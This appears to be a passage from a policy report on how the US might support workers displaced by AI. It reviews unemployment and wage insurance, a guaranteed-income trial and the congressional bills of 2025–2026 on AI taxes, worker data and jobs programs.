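A permanent federal program adds weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it is much smaller than the one the team wanted. It normally adds 13 weeks or half the state's regular maximum, whichever is less, and some states can add up to 20. In Arkansas the normal extension would be 6 weeks, for a total of 18. The program is not active in any state now. Congress usually adds temporary benefits during recessions, and did so nine times between 1958 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2023). This works if Congress acts quickly,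 but it would do less for people who lost their jobs to AI while the wider economy was doing well. A Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, would set a national minimum number of weeks.

Many unemployed people still get no unemployment benefits. CBPP's *Unemployment Benefits Reach Fewer Than a Fifth of Jobless Workers*, a chart that accompanied a February 2023 article, shows that this was the case in 34 states. More recently, the National Employment Law Project found in *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* that the number of recipients had fallen in several southeastern and midwestern states even as hiring slowed. The rules also generally exclude people without recent earnings, so a graduate who can't find a first job gets no benefits, however many weeks the state offers.

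### Wage insurance

People who lose a long-held job often have to choose between a long search and a lower-paid job. According to figures the White House team used, those with more than 20 years' experience in the old job earned nearly a quarter less in the new one. Wage insurance makes the lower-paid job easier to accept by replacing part of the lost pay. Obama had proposed replacing up to half of it.

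The government's Trade Adjustment Assistance, which provided training and income support, already included a small program of this kind for people aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the gap between old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years, for workers earning up to $50,000. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $37,000 would get $4,000 a year.

The age limit made it possible to test the program, because workers just above and just below 50 are otherwise much alike. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared the two groups using Census Bureau data on workers and their employers. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the first two years and earned more in the long run, according to *Wage Insurance* (2024), the economists' summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. This was the opposite of the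 main worry described in a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of the study, that people might rush into unsuitable jobs and stay poorly paid after the payments stopped. The government saved money overall, because these workers collected fewer other benefits and paid more tax.

This is stronger evidence than the training studies offer, because nobody chose which side of 50 a worker was on. But it applies most directly to people of about that age who lost jobs to trade. A program for people displaced by AI would also save less if they had no comparable benefits to give up when they took a job. Workers under Trade Adjustment Assistance could give up unusually generous ones, including income support that averaged $23,000.

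The White House team suggested exploring whether to extend Trade Adjustment Assistance to people displaced by automation. Instead, the law authorizing the program expired, and since 1 July 2022 the Department of Labor has been unable to accept petitions or certify new groups of workers. The department used to certify more than 100,000 people a year. By March 2025, according to the department's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025), 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that it had no power to carry out. A House bill from March 2026, the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), would revive the program.

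### Pay and taxes

The White House team also wanted to raise pay directly and to tax income from wealth more heavily, in case AI shifted national income from workers to owners. It argued that a higher federal minimum wage could lift at least 4.6 million people out of poverty, but the minimum was still $7.25 an hour at the end of 2025, the same as in 2016. A new rule would have extended overtime pay to 4.2 million more workers, but a court blocked it before the 2016 report came out, and it never took effect. The team also repeated Obama's proposals to raise the top tax rate on capital gains and dividends to 28 percent, tax the gains on inherited assets, and restore the stricter estate tax of 2009. In 2017, Congress instead roughly doubled the amount exempt from estate tax.

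### The case against a universal basic income

The team argued against only one popular idea, which was replacing the existing safety net with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. Its reasons came from a speech Jason Furman had given in July 2016. Furman noted that the idea had supporters on the right, on the left and among technologists, who wanted the payment to replace some or all programs such as food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

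Furman thought the danger of automation was that people would lack the skills for the good jobs it created, or would fail to find them. He did not expect it to make most people unemployable. Training and help with finding work address that problem directly, while cash does not. In his view, a basic income started from "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed".

One proposal Furman cited was by Elizabeth Rhodes, Matt Krisiloff and Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI. Rhodes went on to help run the largest recent American test of unconditional cash, at the nonprofit OpenResearch. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois whose household incomes were no more than three times the federal poverty level. They randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three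 years, and the other 2,000 got $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 percent. At the start, 58 percent of participants had jobs, according to Pathways to Work, a federal collection of research on employment programs.

People who got $1,000 a month worked somewhat less than the comparison group:

| Outcome | Effect of the $1,000 payments |
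|---|---|
| Share of participants in the labor market | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Hours worked | 1 to 2 fewer a week |
| Participant's own income, excluding the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Household income, excluding the payments | About 28 cents lower per dollar received |
| Average period without a job | 0.8 months longer, compared with 7.8 months |

Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. The data rule out even small improvements in the quality of their jobs. They were no more likely to start a business, and the study found no significant effect on education. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. OpenResearch also found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely.

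These results support the part of Furman's argument about employment. Receiving $1,000 a month let people search for work longer but did not solve the problem of getting them into good jobs. The results give less support to the fear that cash would make people give up work. Earnings and hours worked fell by about 5 to 6 percent, a moderate amount for such a large payment. Smaller payments have had smaller effects or none. Neither $400 a month in Chelsea, Massachusetts, nor $333 a month for new mothers in four cities had a significant effect on employment.

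The trial doesn't test the idea Furman mainly criticized, replacing the safety net with a basic income. Its organizers tried hard to preserve participants' other benefits. They excluded people who lived in subsidized housing or received disability payments, because those people might have lost that support, and Illinois passed a law protecting recipients' food assistance, Medicaid and several other benefits. Texas protected fewer programs. A basic income that replaced these programs would leave some families with less than they have now, and the trial can't show how they would respond. It also can't show what would happen to wages, prices and taxes if everyone received the money, or how people would behave if they expected to receive it for life.

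## What do policymakers, economists and AI companies propose now?

The White House lost interest in AI and jobs soon after Obama left office. In March 2017 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that job losses from AI were "not even on our radar screen" and might be 50 to 100 years away. The first Trump administration promoted apprenticeships and AI skills but created no program for workers displaced by AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Labor Department to examine how well federal programs could help such workers. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

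The present administration expects AI to be good for workers. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House promised that AI would improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". It still allowed for some job losses, and asked the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining and set up a research hub on AI and work. In early 2026 the department published guidance on teaching people to use AI. The CEA, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and focused on which countries would pull ahead. The White House also issued a framework for AI legislation. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn's "TRUMP America AI Act" would write nearly all of it into law. Although the administration emphasizes retraining, its 2026 budget request would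 have cut the main training programs. The Action Plan also contains no new benefits for people who lose their jobs and no tax on AI, both of which many Democrats in Congress now want.

### Collecting better data

Republicans and Democrats have agreed most easily on measuring AI's effect on jobs. In *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, Mittal and Manning counted six bills on those impacts from the year to 15 March 2026. The bills mainly aim to gather data and support training.

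One of the six, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, comes from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, according to ESG Dive. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Republican Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, is broader. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes plans to add questions about AI to federal surveys, track workers as they move between affected jobs, and develop tests of which tasks AI can do. The bill would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

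Layoff reports would miss most of the effects economists have found so far, because employers have mainly cut hiring. The reports would also depend on companies' accounts of their own motives, and Mittal and Manning question whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. Liya Palagashvili of Mercatus, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested a better approach at a Senate hearing in July 2026. She would add workers' occupations to the wage records that employers already file, and link surveys of AI use to each firm's hiring and pay. Economists could then compare how many junior programmers are hired by firms that do and don't use AI, without asking firms to explain their decisions. They would still have to allow for other differences between the firms.

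The AI Workforce Training Act, also bipartisan, would give companies a tax credit for teaching AI skills to their staff. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, put the credit at 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee each year, a limit reached at about $8,300 of spending per employee. The credit would support people who already have jobs, and part of it would pay for training that companies would have provided anyway.

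A bipartisan pair of House members has also released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. Much of the debate has been about its plan to override state AI laws, but the employment law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* that the draft would also affect how employers manage layoffs and how closely the government monitors the job market.

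The larger spending proposals come from Democrats and from Bernie Sanders, an independent. The proposals differ in who would get help, when, and who would pay.

| Proposal | Who would benefit | Trigger | Source of money | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Senator Wyden) | Unemployed people, with extra help for those AI displaces | Job loss; longer benefits at 8.5 percent unemployment | Data center taxes, in a separate bill | Draft, October |
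| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Senator Kelly) | Unemployed people, trainees and small businesses | Job loss, or enrolment in a program | Taxes on AI use, AI profits and digital advertising | Introduced in September |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Representative Casar) | People who need work | Tax rate rises when unemployment passes 5 percent | Tax on AI tokens or revenue | In House committees since August |
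| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Senator Sanders) | All Americans | None | One-time tax on AI companies, paid in stock | Introduced in June |

### Stronger unemployment insurance

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released his draft on 23 October. According to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the draft would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. The draft expands on his *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), which is still in committee. A new jobseeker's allowance would support people the regular system leaves out, such as gig workers. Depending on the eligibility rules, it might also reach graduates who can't find a first job.

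Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Since the Second World War, US unemployment has been that high only in the worst recessions. For the rate to rise that far from November's 4.0 percent, between 7 and 8 million more people would have to be unemployed. The 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counts as missing would add less than one percentage point, even if everyone who would have held them were looking for work. AI could therefore do a lot of damage in particular occupations without triggering the longer benefits.

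A separate program called Transition Wages is meant for people in that position. It would support workers displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake gives the limit as 26 extra weeks but also cites a report of income support lasting up to two years. Officials would have to decide which job losses AI had caused, which could be as slow as investigating petitions under Trade Adjustment Assistance. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, recommends strengthening the safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason", so officials wouldn't need to determine the cause. Most of Wyden's draft does the same.

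Wyden would raise money by imposing a new tax on data center operators and ending several of their tax breaks, including one that lets them deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Because these changes are in a separate bill, Congress could pass the benefits without the funding. A tax proposed by Representative Andrea Salinas, of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers, gives a sense of how much such a tax could raise. She projects $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters, a little over half of what the government spends on its main training programs. Salinas would spend the money on other things, such as public lands and affordable housing.

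Even generous unemployment insurance is designed for people who can find new work before the payments stop. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well.

### Taxing AI to pay for training and jobs

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would create an AI Horizon Fund with $30 billion from the Treasury, about nine times the annual budget of the main training programs. The fund would repay the money over time from the three taxes listed in the table. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes grants for paid work that leads to careers relying on human judgment, trust and physical presence. Kelly would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of previous pay for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750,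 unless the final rules capped benefits. The maximum in Mississippi is now $235 a week.

*Democrats pivot on AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, had criticized the "scant details" in the plan that Kelly released in 2025. The bill is much more specific, but Kelly's office did not respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise.

The bill's definition of AI use is also a problem. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, pointed out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines each unit as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes of plain text is roughly 1,700 words, while a five-megabyte image is 500 times as large. If each unit carried the same tax, a decorative picture could be taxed far more than a legal memo that replaced a day of a junior lawyer's work.

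Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would tax tokens instead. Tokens are the units of text that AI models process, often a word or part of one, and AI companies already use them to bill large customers. Under his bill, a company would pay either 2 percent of the market value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI, whichever is larger. A company with $100 million in AI revenue and tokens worth $120 million would pay $3 million, because 2 percent of the tokens' value is only $2.4 million. If it gave large discounts and its tokens were worth $200 million, it would pay $4 million. Casar told an interviewer, in remarks excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that having two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

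The tax rates would rise with unemployment. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, reports that the bill uses a measure called U-4, which counts the unemployed plus people who have given up looking because they think there are no jobs for them. The starting rates would apply while U-4 is no higher than 5 percent. Nobody would have to prove that AI had caused the unemployment, but job losses from a financial crisis could therefore also raise taxes on AI companies.

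The money would go to a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits, unions and others to create jobs. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) lists housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care as work it would fund. At the starting rates, every $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in about $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs if each cost $60,000 a year. A one-percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate puts about 1.7 million people out of work, so the program could offset mass unemployment only if AI revenue or the tax rate grew enormously.

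### Would a tax on AI do more harm than good?

A tax on AI use would discourage some uses that help workers. Will Rinehart told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that generative AI raises productivity most for lower-skilled workers. A token tax also treats all uses alike, including getting help with a task, which the payroll study did not link to slower employment growth. Kelly's tax on excess profits should discourage use less, because it depends on what AI companies earn rather than how much their customers use AI.

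Supporters reply that the tax system already favors machines. An employer pays payroll taxes of 7.65 percent on most wages, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000, and nothing comparable on software that does the same work. Casar says his tax would offset part of this advantage, and Osmonbekov quotes Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, making a similar case for taxing tokens and robots. The argument is sound, but a tax of 2 or 3 percent is too small to save many jobs and probably too small to slow productivity much. Both effects would grow as the rate rose.

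Opponents can also argue that Congress would be acting too soon. Palagashvili told the Senate hearing that early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. Mittal and Manning warn that overreacting could waste money and underpreparing could leave workers without support. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, says uncertainty "is no excuse" for withholding policies that could help workers now. Jason Goldman, a technologist who worked in the Obama White House, supported Kelly's bill, saying he had "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did" as internet platforms grew.

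Automatic triggers best answer the objection that policymakers are acting too soon, because much of the cost arises only if unemployment rises. Their weakness is that the unemployment rate may not reflect the harm to young people.

### What AI companies suggest

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact*, a set of ideas for further research, grouped by how disruptive AI turns out to be. Anthropic suggested grants for on-the-job training in every scenario. For larger disruptions, it listed a tax on tokens or computing power and a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for AI. For the most extreme disruptions, it listed a national fund that would own stakes in AI. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also includes a public wealth fund, and benefits that expand automatically when measures of displacement pass a set level.

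These ideas overlap a good deal with the bills in Congress, but publishing them commits neither company to anything. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on tokens, five times Casar's starting rate.

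### Jobs or cash payments

Sanders's bill comes closest to a basic income. It would require the largest AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund, which would make yearly payments to Americans and support services such as health care. According to Thomson Reuters, Sanders argues that everyone should share the wealth AI creates because AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity". The payments could be small. If the fund held $1 trillion of stock and divided 4 percent of its value equally among Americans each year, each person would get about $120 a year, compared with the $1,000 a month that recipients got in the OpenResearch trial.

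Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, wants policy to aim for full employment instead, meaning that everyone who wants a job can find one. In his 2020 book *Economic Dignity*, he defined dignity as being able to care for one's family, to pursue one's potential and a sense of purpose, and to work without domination or humiliation. Cash helps most with caring for a family. It also gives people some power to refuse a bad job, but they still need a better one to be available.

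In Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements, Sperling praised the bill's expansion of national service jobs because they would give "entry level workers being squeezed out by AI" experience, judgment and managerial skills. If AI is weakest at what people learn through practice, as the payroll study suggested, these jobs could give young people some of the practice that employers no longer provide. In The American Prospect, Casar calls for a broader jobs program modeled on Franklin Roosevelt's.

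The main drawback is that a public job at $60,000 a year costs as much as paying five people $1,000 a month. Public jobs also do little for people who can't work because of illness or caring duties. Full employment will also be harder to achieve if AI can eventually do most of the work that the public would pay for. For now, with unemployment at 4.0 percent and the clearest damage among beginners, Sperling's approach fits the problem better than a payment to everyone. Kelly's and Wyden's bills would still give cash to people between jobs, which Sperling also supports.

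### What the November 2026 elections change

None of these proposals has become law. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That includes Casar's bill, which was before two House committees, according to U.S. Congress records. Democrats won both houses in November and will control the new Congress.

Wyden gains the most, because he is now in line to chair the Finance Committee, which Blake had expected to be a serious obstacle under Republican control. Wyden's draft also has the support of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. In late September, neither Kelly nor Sanders had a co-sponsor, and Democrats had not agreed on one approach to AI's economic effects.

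President Trump can still veto anything they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats could use a special budget procedure to avoid that threshold for taxes and some spending, but Trump could veto those bills too. Before the election, the CHRO Association put the chance of Congress enacting the administration's own framework at "near zero" if Democrats took either chamber. The data bills have better prospects than the rest because they have Republican sponsors and the PREPARE Act would set up the kind of research hub the Action Plan called for.
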